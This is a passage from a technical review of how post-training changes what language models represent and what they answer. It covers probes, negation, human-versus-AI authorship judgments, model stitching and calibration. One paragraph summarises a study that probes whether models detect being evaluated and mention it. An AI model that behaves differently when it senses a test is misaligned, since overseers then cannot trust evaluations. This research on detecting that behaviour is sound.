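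The two Gemma models show the same repair, but the evidence is weaker because their base versions failed Laubrock's 30% limit on answer probability. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had no gap to repair. In OLMo 3, $d'$ for the answers fell from 4.54 to 3.80, which would count as a gap that first appears after post-training. The gap is tiny, because the corresponding AUCs are 0.999 and 0.996 and $d'$ magnifies differences near the ceiling.

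The failures were specific to negation. On the plain versions of the statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India"), every OLMo 2 and Apertus checkpoint scored 4.38 or more. When Laubrock trained a probe on the plain statements and applied it to the negated ones in the same base model, it sorted them the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. The probe's direction apparently encoded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same direction, though Laubrock did not check this for individual statements. After SFT, the equivalent probe sorted the negated statements the right way round, with a $d'$ of 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus.

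The result also held when the statement came before the question instead of after it. The base models did even worse, at −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, but their SFT versions still reached 3.42 and 4.54.

A set of statements about diverse facts, none of them negated, shows what happens when knowledge is the limit. The probes themselves scored only about 2 on these:

| Model | Base: probe / answers | Final: probe / answers | Gap in $d'$ |
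|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 / 1.79 | 2.05 / 1.84 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 / 1.41 | 2.09 / 1.68 | 0.54 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.82 / 0.81 | 1.93 / 1.46 | 1.01 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.24 / 1.64 | 2.26 / 1.97 | 0.60 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.28 / 1.94 | 2.15 / 1.77 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 / 1.61 | 1.64 / 1.34 | 0.28 → 0.30 |

The gaps between probe and answer scores were already small in the base models, except in Gemma's, which had low answer probabilities. Post-training changed the gaps little. In OLMo 3, probe and answer scores fell together, so the gap stayed the same. For ordinary facts, then, these base models already use most of the information a probe can find. Their large failures came when they had to combine a fact with a negation.

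### Recalling word pairs: fewer errors after SFT

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo 2 7B at the same stages of post-training on their word-pair task. The model made 194 errors in 400 trials before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, the final stage. Its answer accuracy rose from 51.5% to 85.5% at SFT, but only to 88% over the two later stages. The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off.

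Ravulapalli and Chadha do not make clear whether the probe figures cover all 400 trials or only the model's errors, the measure they use elsewhere. If they cover all trials, the gap shrank from 27 points to 10. If they cover only errors, the gap's exact size is unknown, but after SFT it could not have been larger than 14.5 points, because the model got only 14.5% of the trials wrong. In the base model it would have been at least 27 points, provided the probe was at least as accurate on trials the model answered correctly as on those it missed. The gap very probably narrowed either way.

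The probe improved too, so the answers were not catching up with unchanged information. The rank correlation between the probe's ranking of the candidates and the model's own rose from 0.367 to 0.667. These results come from one model, and the data are not yet public.

### Human or AI: post-training makes the answers worse

Laubrock's main experiment asked the models whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The human texts were chat messages that psychology students wrote for the study, segments of articles from a local newspaper, and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock matched them with AI-written counterparts and cut the chat messages to 25 words. The experiment used 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries in all. Nobody had published the students' messages, so the models cannot have memorised them.

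Probes told the two kinds of text apart well. Across base and post-trained models, the median $d'$ was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996. The answers did far worse. This table gives their $d'$ before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt:

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Mean change |
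|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 | −0.45 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 | −0.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 | −0.06 |

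Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The mean change over the six families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. The increase for OLMo 3 on the summaries is unreliable because the model put only about 30% of its probability on the two answer words.

Pretraining produced most of the gap between the probes and the models' answers. The base models' answers averaged −0.27 on the chat messages, 0.11 on the newspaper segments and 0.42 on the summaries, between 1.6 and 3.3 below the median probe. Post-training widened the gap by lowering the answers a further 0.34.

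Averaged over all 18 cells of the table, the answers scored 0.09 in the base models and −0.25 in the post-trained ones. The post-trained average was even lower, at −0.35, when Laubrock gave those models their own chat templates, so the unfamiliar plain prompt does not explain the decline.

A user might not have noticed these changes in $d'$, because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The $d'$ values describe how strongly the model leaned towards that answer from text to text, so they can change without changing any reply. The replies varied both before and after post-training in only three comparisons, where $d'$ fell by 0.45 to 0.95.

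#### When the change happened

Most of the decline in this study came from SFT, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and then stayed near −0.45 through DPO and RLVR. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and remained close to zero through three more stages. On the newspaper segments, OLMo 2 and both OLMo 3 lines, Think and Instruct, also fell at the SFT stage. On the chat messages, however, the Instruct line declined only at the DPO stage, from −0.09 to −0.30, so preference training may also matter in some cases.

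#### How far the result holds up

The average decline is better supported than any single value in the table. It was −0.23 with a paraphrased prompt and −0.30 with the question placed before the text. With the question first, however, two families rose slightly or clearly, and the average was no longer statistically significant. Over all three prompts the mean was −0.29, with an interval from −0.54 to −0.03. Only 8 of the 18 cells fell with every prompt. The five highest values among the base models all dropped, by 0.47 to 0.96, and some of that drop would be expected if those values had been high partly by chance.

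Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt reliably improved answers on the chat messages for 8 of 11 models, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five pairs that Laubrock could compare. For Gemma 3 4B on the chat messages, the values with 16 examples were 0.48 for the base version and −0.27 for the post-trained one. If post-training had only made the models less sure how to interpret the question, the examples should have narrowed the gap.

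The probe side of the gap is harder to interpret. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the median probe, and was almost perfect on the other two sets. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, found that classifiers trained on the text alone performed at chance on facts. In the authorship task, an accurate probe is mostly evidence that human and AI texts use different words, which a probe could detect in any network that represents words.

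Those differences also vary by type of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments sorted the chat messages in the wrong order in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with median values of about −0.5. Each probe learned from labels which features marked an AI text in its own set, while the models had to answer without that information. An accurate probe is therefore not sufficient evidence that a model "knows" who wrote a message.

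Whether the gap widened also depends on where the probe takes its input. Probes on the tokens of the text itself changed little with post-training, so the gap measured there widened. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, newly trained probes got worse in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. In the upper third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, for example, the probe lost 0.90 on the textbook summaries while the answers lost 0.50, so the gap narrowed. On the newspaper segments, the same model's probe lost 0.52 and its answers lost 0.82, so the gap widened.

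### Recall during reinforcement learning on code

The gap between probe and answer accuracy may also have widened in OLMo 3's RL-Zero line, which skips SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave word-pair prompts with ten pairs to several checkpoints of a version trained on programming tasks. Over 2,400 training steps, answer accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, while probe accuracy showed no detectable trend.

The gap would then have widened by about 8 points, but the evidence is thin. With 300 trials per checkpoint, an 8-point fall in answer accuracy is only about twice its standard error. The lack of a trend over five checkpoints also doesn't prove that the probe's accuracy stayed constant. In another analysis of training on code rewards in the same paper, the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. If that figure applies to the same trials, probe and answer accuracy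 fell by nearly the same amount and the gap barely changed. Either way, narrow training on code seems to have weakened recall from the prompt, which it did not reward.

### What might decide the direction

Post-training may help where the base model has room to improve. The results on negated statements fit this well, since only the models that got them wrong improved. The authorship results don't fit, because the base models' answers were also far less accurate than the probes on that task, but they got worse after post-training.

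A better candidate is whether the training data contain the task. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and a sample of Apertus's. Both had many requests to judge whether a statement is true, with 2,685 for OLMo 2 and an estimated 2,300 for Apertus, whose examples often included negations. Laubrock found no requests in either to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The search covered only two models and used fixed word patterns, so it could have missed unusual phrasings. But Laubrock also ran a training experiment in which adding about 2,000 authorship judgments moved the answers up or down, which also suggests that the examples matter.

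Without such examples, a model may rely on a general notion of what AI writing looks like. In the chat messages, the AI used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students did. Most post-trained models instead treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI author, so their notion was wrong for this set. Qwen3 already had this notion before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 weighted the same features in the opposite direction, which was mostly correct, and it was the only model whose answers about the chat messages improved.

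Post-training had no consistent effect on a third task, in which Laubrock tested whether models could tell hotel reviews by real guests from reviews that people were paid to invent. It lowered the sensitivity of Gemma 3 4B, raised that of Qwen3 8B, and had little effect on OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3. Differences in training data could explain this, but the data for Qwen and Gemma are not public.

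The studies by Laubrock and by Ravulapalli and Chadha are recent preprints. The largest model in any of these post-training comparisons has 12 billion parameters. Other researchers can rerun the tests on negated statements with public data, but not the tests on authorship texts, because Laubrock is not free to share those texts.

The evidence for larger systems is only suggestive. In pilot tests, Laubrock gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the same chat messages, including some they had written, and asked whether a human or an AI wrote each one. With each of five prompts, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written and Claude at most 14%. Claude's confidence ratings nevertheless separated human from AI messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so its low rate of "AI" answers came at least partly from a bias against giving that answer. Neither company has released a base version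 of its model, so outside researchers cannot tell whether post-training caused the bias.

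## Whether post-training changes the representation or its readout

In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe could already separate true from false negated statements like the one about Bokaro. After SFT, both models judged such statements almost perfectly. SFT could have corrected the answers by changing either the representation of the statement in the activations or the readout, which turns that representation into an answer.

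The boundary between representation and readout is partly a matter of definition, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Laubrock draws it by position in the prompt, treating activations on the words of the statement as the representation and activations on the words after it, up to the final colon, as part of the readout.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher can probe the post-trained model in two ways. A refitted probe learns its weights anew from the post-trained model's activations. A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned on the base model. Comparing the two helps to identify what changed:

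| What post-training changed | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only the computation after the probed activations | As good as before | As good as before |
| The direction that carries the information | Worse | As good as before |
| The amount of information, which fell | Worse | Worse |

A frozen probe can fail even if no information is lost. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the base model represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If training rotates this direction by 90 degrees, so that true statements move to (0, 1) and false ones to (0, −1), the frozen probe gives every statement a score of zero, but a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. If the later layers adapted to the rotation, the model's answers would not change.

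For smaller rotations, the loss depends on the angle $\theta$ between the old and new directions. If the activations vary equally in all directions and the two classes stay equally far apart, then

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d'_{\text{refitted}} \cdot \cos\theta.$$

With a cosine of 0.72, for example, $d'$ falls from 3 to 2.16 and AUC from 0.98 to 0.94. A constant shift of all activations can also make the frozen probe fail, because it puts the probe's threshold in the wrong place. This lowers accuracy but leaves AUC and $d'$ unchanged.

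A refitted probe has the opposite weakness, because it can succeed on information the model does not use. If post-training zeroed every later weight on the truth direction, a probe placed before those weights would work just as well. On the chat messages in Laubrock's authorship task, a probe on the average of the text's input vectors, taken before the first layer, did about as well ($d'$ of 1.48) as probes deep in the network.

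*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studies whether models detect that they are being tested. It builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluation, and refits the probe at each training stage of OLMo 3 Think 7B and 32B. The probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests better after SFT than before, and the later stages added little. The base model's probe direction had a cosine similarity with the post-trained directions of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, whereas the directions after SFT, DPO and the final stage were almost identical (0.998 or more). SFT therefore strengthened the signal and rotated it, although some of the rotation could come from the chat template.

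The models also became more likely to mention being tested. A judge model found at least a weak sign of this in 0.5% of the 7B base model's replies and 3.7% after SFT. But the prompts with the strongest probe signal were hardly more likely than others to produce such a reply. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every checkpoint. A correlation is hard to detect with so few positive replies, so the model's output may still depend on the signal. However, the result shows that a stronger refitted probe does not guarantee a closer link between the probe's score and what the model writes.

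### Truth directions in Llama and Mistral

The direction for truth seems to rotate much less. Du and colleagues compared it between base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used five kinds of statement to fit the direction and a sixth to test it. This table gives the accuracy on the instruction-tuned models of a probe refitted to them and of a probe frozen from the base model:

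| Test statements | Llama: refitted / frozen | Difference, in points | Mistral: refitted / frozen | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 94.7% / 95.9% | +1.3 | 95.9% / 95.8% | −0.1 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% / 98.9% | +3.8 | 84.1% / 88.8% | +4.7 |
| Home countries of inventors | 88.7% / 92.2% | +3.5 | 87.9% / 90.2% | +2.3 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% / 96.5% | −2.3 | 99.1% / 98.9% | −0.2 |
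| Symbols of elements | 96.2% / 95.1% | −1.1 | 79.9% / 84.2% | +4.3 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% / 80.9% | −1.6 | 76.1% / 76.3% | +0.2 |

The frozen probe was never more than 2.3 points worse and was better in seven of the twelve comparisons. On Llama's Tülu 3 SFT model, the differences were smaller, from −0.4 to +2.2 points. Du and colleagues left out Mistral's SFT version because its results were at chance.

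Activations can differ between the two models even when accuracy is similar. On statements about cities, the frozen Llama probe scored 81.1% on the base model it was trained on and 95.9% on the instruction-tuned model. Either tuning moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or it shifted all the activations so that the probe's threshold fitted better.

Steering experiments gave similar results. Du and colleagues added the truth direction to the middle-layer activations, or subtracted it, to flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change, so 1 would be a complete flip. The base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.92 in the post-trained Llama models and 0.64 to 0.89 in Mistral Instruct. In each case, the post-trained model's own direction scored within 0.04 of the base model's.

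Using the same method, Du and colleagues found a change in how the models refuse harmful requests. When they removed Llama Instruct's own refusal direction from its activations, refusals fell from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's refusal direction instead left them at 95%. A direction from the base model therefore does not automatically work in the post-trained one, which makes the good transfer of the truth direction informative.

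#### Patching that works in one direction

Du and colleagues also copied single activations between runs, a method called activation patching. They took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", saved the activation at one position and layer while the model processed the true sentence, and inserted it into the run on the false one. If the log-odds of "TRUE" rose, that activation carried relevant information. Within each model, patching had this effect at the city, the country and the last token. Maps of the effect by position and layer correlated at 0.98 or more between base and instruction-tuned models on every set of statements.

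Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. Evidently the post-trained model's later layers can still use the base model's activations, while the base model's later layers never learned to use whatever post-training added.

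Du and colleagues did not compare their probes with answers that the models gave freely, so none of these tests measures the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. Their results make it unlikely that post-training erases or replaces the truth direction in these two model families, but they don't show whether the models' answers follow that direction, or whether post-training changed how closely they follow it.

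### Text positions and the answer position

Laubrock applied frozen probes to the base and final versions of all six model families, at two places in the authorship prompts. One probe used the average activation over the text itself, and the other used the activation at the last position, where the answer forms. Laubrock standardised each checkpoint's activations separately, so a constant shift between checkpoints could not affect the result. Laubrock then measured how much lower $d'$ was for a probe transferred from the other checkpoint than for a probe trained on the checkpoint being tested.

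On the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. But much of this agreement is uninformative, because the probes had already reached the highest possible score in 89% of cases for textbook summaries and 67% for newspaper segments. The chat messages left more room for a loss, and the largest loss in any model was 0.16. At the last position, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9.

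Refitted probes still worked where the answer forms, with only a partial loss of accuracy in some model families, which suggests that the direction was mostly rotated. Post-training changed the representation at that point much more than it changed the encoding of the text.

A frozen probe tests only one direction, so it can miss other changes in how the text is encoded. Laubrock also used a similarity index, which is 1 for identical arrangements, to compare the overall arrangement of activations in the base and instruction-tuned models. For the text, the index was at least 0.97 in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, but its median in the two Gemma 3 models was 0.80 to 0.83. Gemma's post-training changed the text activations substantially, even though the authorship direction survived.

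### Combining the layers of two checkpoints

Probes cannot show whether post-training altered the answers by changing the representation or its readout. To find out, Laubrock built hybrids from the base and SFT checkpoints of two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Each hybrid takes its first layers from one checkpoint and the rest from the other checkpoint of the same model, a technique called model stitching. The two parts need no conversion step between them because SFT started from the base model's weights. The hybrids still wrote fluent text.

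If SFT had changed only the last steps before the answer, a hybrid's upper layers should decide how well it judges. On the textbook summaries, where SFT had made the authorship judgments worse, the lower layers mattered more:

| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | Answer $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | All base | All base | 0.43 |
| Apertus | All SFT | All SFT | −0.04 |
| Apertus | First 8 from base | SFT | 0.59 |
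| Apertus | First 8 from SFT | Base | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | All base | All base | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 | All SFT | All SFT | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | First 16 from base | SFT | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 | First 6 from SFT | Base | −0.48 |

Eight early layers from the Apertus base model were enough to restore its performance, even with 24 SFT layers above them, and six early SFT layers gave the OLMo 2 base model the full deficit. The evidence for the early layers was weaker on the chat messages. Early base layers again removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but reproducing that effect in a base model took 16 early SFT layers, as eight were not enough in either family.

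Some hybrids scored outside the range between the base and SFT models they were built from. An Apertus hybrid with eight SFT layers at the bottom scored −0.50, worse than both models, while one with a single SFT layer at the bottom scored 0.73, better than both. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids per family on the summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 were reliably outside the range. Part of each result may therefore come from joining two networks that were not trained together.

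As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested the hybrids on judging statements about diverse facts, which SFT had hardly affected. Only one of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside its parents' range, so stitching does not disrupt every judgment. But the models were good at judging these facts and near chance at judging authorship, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A better control would be a task on which the models are near chance both before and after SFT.

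For negated statements, the improvement from SFT depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, well before the final layers that produce the output scores. Apertus SFT kept its perfect score when its first eight layers came from the base model, but lost most of the improvement with 12 base layers and all of it with 16. In the opposite hybrid, replacing the base model's first 12 layers with SFT layers completely corrected its answers. OLMo 2 SFT also kept its improvement with eight base layers and lost it with 16.

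### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Stitching changes the activations at every position of the prompt at once. To find which positions matter, Laubrock ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and, after a chosen layer, replaced one model's activations on some of the words with the other's. The remaining layers then completed the computation. These are the results for the textbook summaries when the exchange took place after layer 16:

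| Model that answers | Other model's activations come from | Answer $d'$, no exchange | Exchange on the text | Exchange after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | SFT | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus SFT | Base | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 base | SFT | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 at all layers tested | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | Base | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 at all layers tested | 0.04 |

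Replacing the activations on the summary had almost no effect at this depth, but replacing those on the question and answer cue after it transferred the full effect of SFT. In the Apertus base model, the resulting effect was again larger than that of SFT.

This fits with the stitching results because a layer applies the same weights at every position, so changed weights in early layers can alter how the model processes the question and the cue as well as the text. By layer 16, the part of the difference that affects the answer is at the positions after the text. Stitching at a layer amounts to exchanging the activations at all positions there, so the two methods are not independent evidence.

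The two families differed in the lower layers. Exchanging text activations never transferred the effect in OLMo 2. In Apertus, the SFT model's text activations produced 22% to 46% of the decline when Laubrock inserted them into the base model at layers 2 to 12, but had no effect from layer 14 upwards. The instruction before the text also accounted for part of the difference in the lower layers of both models. It mentions humans and AI, so the two options are already in context when either model processes the text.

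#### Where the repair of negation begins

Laubrock repeated the exchange on 100 pairs of negated statements, inserting activations from the post-trained model into the base model at 12 different layers. The table shows what share of the improvement the base model gained:

| Model | Largest share from the statement's own words | Share from the words after it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (32 layers) | 82%, at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
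| Apertus (32 layers) | 23%, at layer 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 19%, at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | 45%, at layer 12 | 100% at layer 20 |

In Apertus, most of the repair appeared at the answer cue, as one would expect if SFT changed the readout, whereas in OLMo 2 most of it appeared first in the words of the statement. The upper layers of the OLMo 2 base model could answer correctly from the SFT model's encoding of "The city of Bokaro is not in India", without SFT themselves. So SFT had changed the representation, and the base model's readout from layer 12 upwards was already good enough. This is an exception to the pattern Du and colleagues found, because activations from the post-trained model worked in the base model.

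SFT changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before the model is given a question. The usual prompt puts the question before the statement, so the SFT model might encode the statement differently only because it has already processed the question. Laubrock tested this by putting the statement first, and the statement activations still accounted for more than 75% of the repair at layer 12.

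The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions rarely gave either permitted answer. In Gemma 3 4B, inserting the post-trained model's statement activations into the base model repaired little, but when Laubrock inserted the base model's statement activations into the post-trained model at layer 11, the post-trained model's $d'$ fell from 3.42 to 0.09. The post-trained encoding was apparently necessary for a good answer but not sufficient, so inserting activations in only one direction can underestimate the role of the statement. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16.

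Exchanging activations shows where two checkpoints differ at a given layer, but not where the difference arose. By layer 16, the answer cue's activations already contain information from the statement, carried there by attention in every lower layer. Exchanging them therefore also transfers any effect of a changed encoding of the statement in those layers. To separate that effect from changes at the cue itself, researchers would have to exchange the statement's activations in all the lower layers at once, which Laubrock did not do.

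### An experiment with the training labels

All of these comparisons start from training that the developers had already finished. Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model to see what would change its authorship judgments. Every version learned from the same 20,000 conversations, drawn from the model's original SFT data. Four versions also learned from 1,994 additional judgments about German news texts:

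- **Correct labels** gave the true author, human or AI.
- **Stereotyped labels** marked the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts as "AI", so they were right only half the time.
- **Random labels** taught the question and its answer words but nothing about authorship.
- **Topic labels** answered an unrelated yes/no question about the subject of the same texts.

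Laubrock trained each version three times, using small add-on matrices instead of updating all the weights. This table gives the average $d'$ of the answers:

| Texts to judge | No judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Topic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
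| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved judgments of newspaper segments and textbook summaries, although other AI models had written those texts. The same labels made judgments of chat messages worse than chance. Stereotyped labels improved judgments of the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were in fact more formal. They seemed to hurt judgments of the newspaper segments, where the AI texts were less formal, but that difference from random labels could be due to chance.

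Training barely changed the probe scores. Refitted probes at the last position scored 2.93 to 3.14 on the newspaper segments after training without judgments or with correct, stereotyped or random labels, compared with 3.14 in the base model. Frozen probes on the text lost at most 0.02, with one exception of 0.15. The answers, however, improved from chance to a $d'$ of 2.18, and this contrast is strong evidence that training changed the readout.

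On newspaper segments, frozen probes at the last position in the upper third of the network got worse by 2.09 after training on correct labels and by 0.86 after training on random ones. Training on random labels thus changed the representations at this position considerably without improving the answers, so the failure of a frozen probe is a poor measure of how much the answers changed, or in which direction.

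Fine-tuning apparently connected the models' answers to a feature the base model already encoded, and the models then applied that feature to chat messages, where it was misleading. Laubrock trained a probe to detect AI-written news in the original base model, then applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe ranked them in the wrong order ($d'$ of −0.44). Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with the answers of models trained on random labels. A classifier that used only word frequencies from the same news texts correlated at 0.32 with the correct-label models, and added almost nothing once Laubrock controlled for the probe.

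The experiment does not explain why the official SFT made OLMo 2's authorship judgments worse. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone left those judgments close to the base model's. The conversations made up only 2% of the official SFT data, so the decline may have come from the other 98% or from the more extensive training.

### Components that training adjusts

The readout can change without new mechanisms. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models a false statement such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" and tested whether they would repeat it or name the sport stored in their weights. Which answer a model gives depends on a few attention heads, the units within a layer that move information from one position to another. Some heads push the model towards the claim in the prompt and others towards the stored fact.

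Base versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B followed a false statement in the prompt in 65% to 87% of cases, and their instruction-tuned versions did so in 22% to 37%. Yet of the attention heads that were among the most important in either version, 60% to 82% were important in both. The connections between components overlapped less, at 39% to 61%. Suppressing five of the heads that favour the prompt made all the models follow it less, while suppressing random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Tuning therefore seems to have changed the balance between existing heads. The change was also narrow, because the tuned models followed the same false fact in 88% to 99% of cases when a longer and more convincing passage presented it.

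*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) points to later layers than Laubrock's stitching does. Zhou derived a next-token distribution from the activations at each layer and measured its distance from the model's final distribution. In six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned model approached its final distribution later in the network than the base model did. The difference persisted when Zhou compared only predictions with similar final confidence. It also persisted on identical text without the chat template, though it was less than half as large as with the template.

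Zhou then swapped feed-forward blocks between the versions. Putting base-model blocks into the late layers of a tuned model removed more of the delay than putting them into the early or middle layers. In Gemma 3 4B, a judge preferred the unmodified tuned model to the one with late base blocks in 94.7% of comparisons on assistant-style prompts. But the late-layer swap lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 85.0% to 92.5%.

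These findings are compatible with Laubrock's because Zhou measured when the prediction of the next token settles, whatever that token is, while Laubrock measured whether the model prefers the right one of two answers. Late layers may produce much of an assistant's style, while earlier layers determine how the model handles a particular judgment.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The first of the superficial alignment hypothesis's two claims is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining. The results from frozen truth probes support this claim, as does the success of base-model activations in post-trained models. However, many of these tests could not have detected new knowledge because they used facts that the base model already encoded. Laubrock's statements about diverse facts left more room for improvement, but the refitted probe's $d'$ changed by an average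 of only −0.04 between the base and final versions of the six model families. Post-training therefore did not noticeably add to what the models encoded about these facts.

The second claim, that alignment training mainly teaches format and style, fits Zhou's late-layer swaps in Gemma but not the results on negated statements. On those statements, SFT took Apertus from worse than chance to a perfect score with the same plain prompt and the same two permitted answers. The improvement came from weights in the lower half of the network, and in OLMo 2, SFT changed how the model encodes the statement itself. Laubrock also cites evidence that the gains from post-training keep growing with the amount of fine-tuning data, which would be surprising if the model only had to learn a format.

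The hypothesis could still hold if the base models judge negated statements well when the prompt includes a few solved examples. SFT would then have made permanent an improvement that a better prompt can produce temporarily. Examples did not eliminate the difference between base and post-trained models on authorship, but post-training had made those judgments worse, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that post-training improves. Testing the base models on negated statements with labelled examples in the prompt would show whether this is true for this task.

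The evidence also covers mainly one stage of training. Laubrock's exchanges between checkpoints stop at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for OLMo 2 and Apertus, and the Gemma models have no public intermediate stages. The exchanges do not test long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where Lambert expects the hypothesis to fail.

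## What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can change how much probability a model gives an answer without changing the answer itself. Suppose a base model gives "True" a probability of 0.67 after the statement "The city of Bokaro is not in India", and its post-trained version gives it 0.92. Both models choose "True" and both are wrong, so their answer accuracy is the same. But when sampled repeatedly, the base model produces the right answer about one time in three and the post-trained model about one time in twelve.

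Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If a calibrated model gives 100 of its answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. Most studies find that base models are fairly well calibrated and that post-training makes them overconfident, but the studies disagree about which stage of post-training is responsible.

### Expected calibration error

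The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use ten bins of equal width. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If it gets 45 of the 60 right (75%) and 24 of the 40 (60%), it is 15 points overconfident on the larger group and exactly calibrated on the smaller one. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 9$ points.

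A low ECE does not require knowledge. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero. Zhu and colleagues saw something close to this in the Pythia base models. On MMLU, every size did only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell as the models grew because the larger ones were less confident.

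A good Brier score is harder to get with uninformative guesses. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUC does not measure calibration, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

ECE values from different papers are often not comparable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts the same number of predictions in each bin and counts only the model's top choice. Xiao and colleagues report one version for the top choice and another that averages over all the options.

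### Token probabilities, meanings and words

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured in three ways. One is token-level confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens. It works well when the answer is a single letter or word, but in free text the probability is divided among different wordings. Asked which country Bokaro is in, a model might give "India" a probability of 0.4, "It's in India" 0.3 and "Bokaro is in India" 0.2. The model then answers India 90% of the time, although no single wording has a probability above 0.4.

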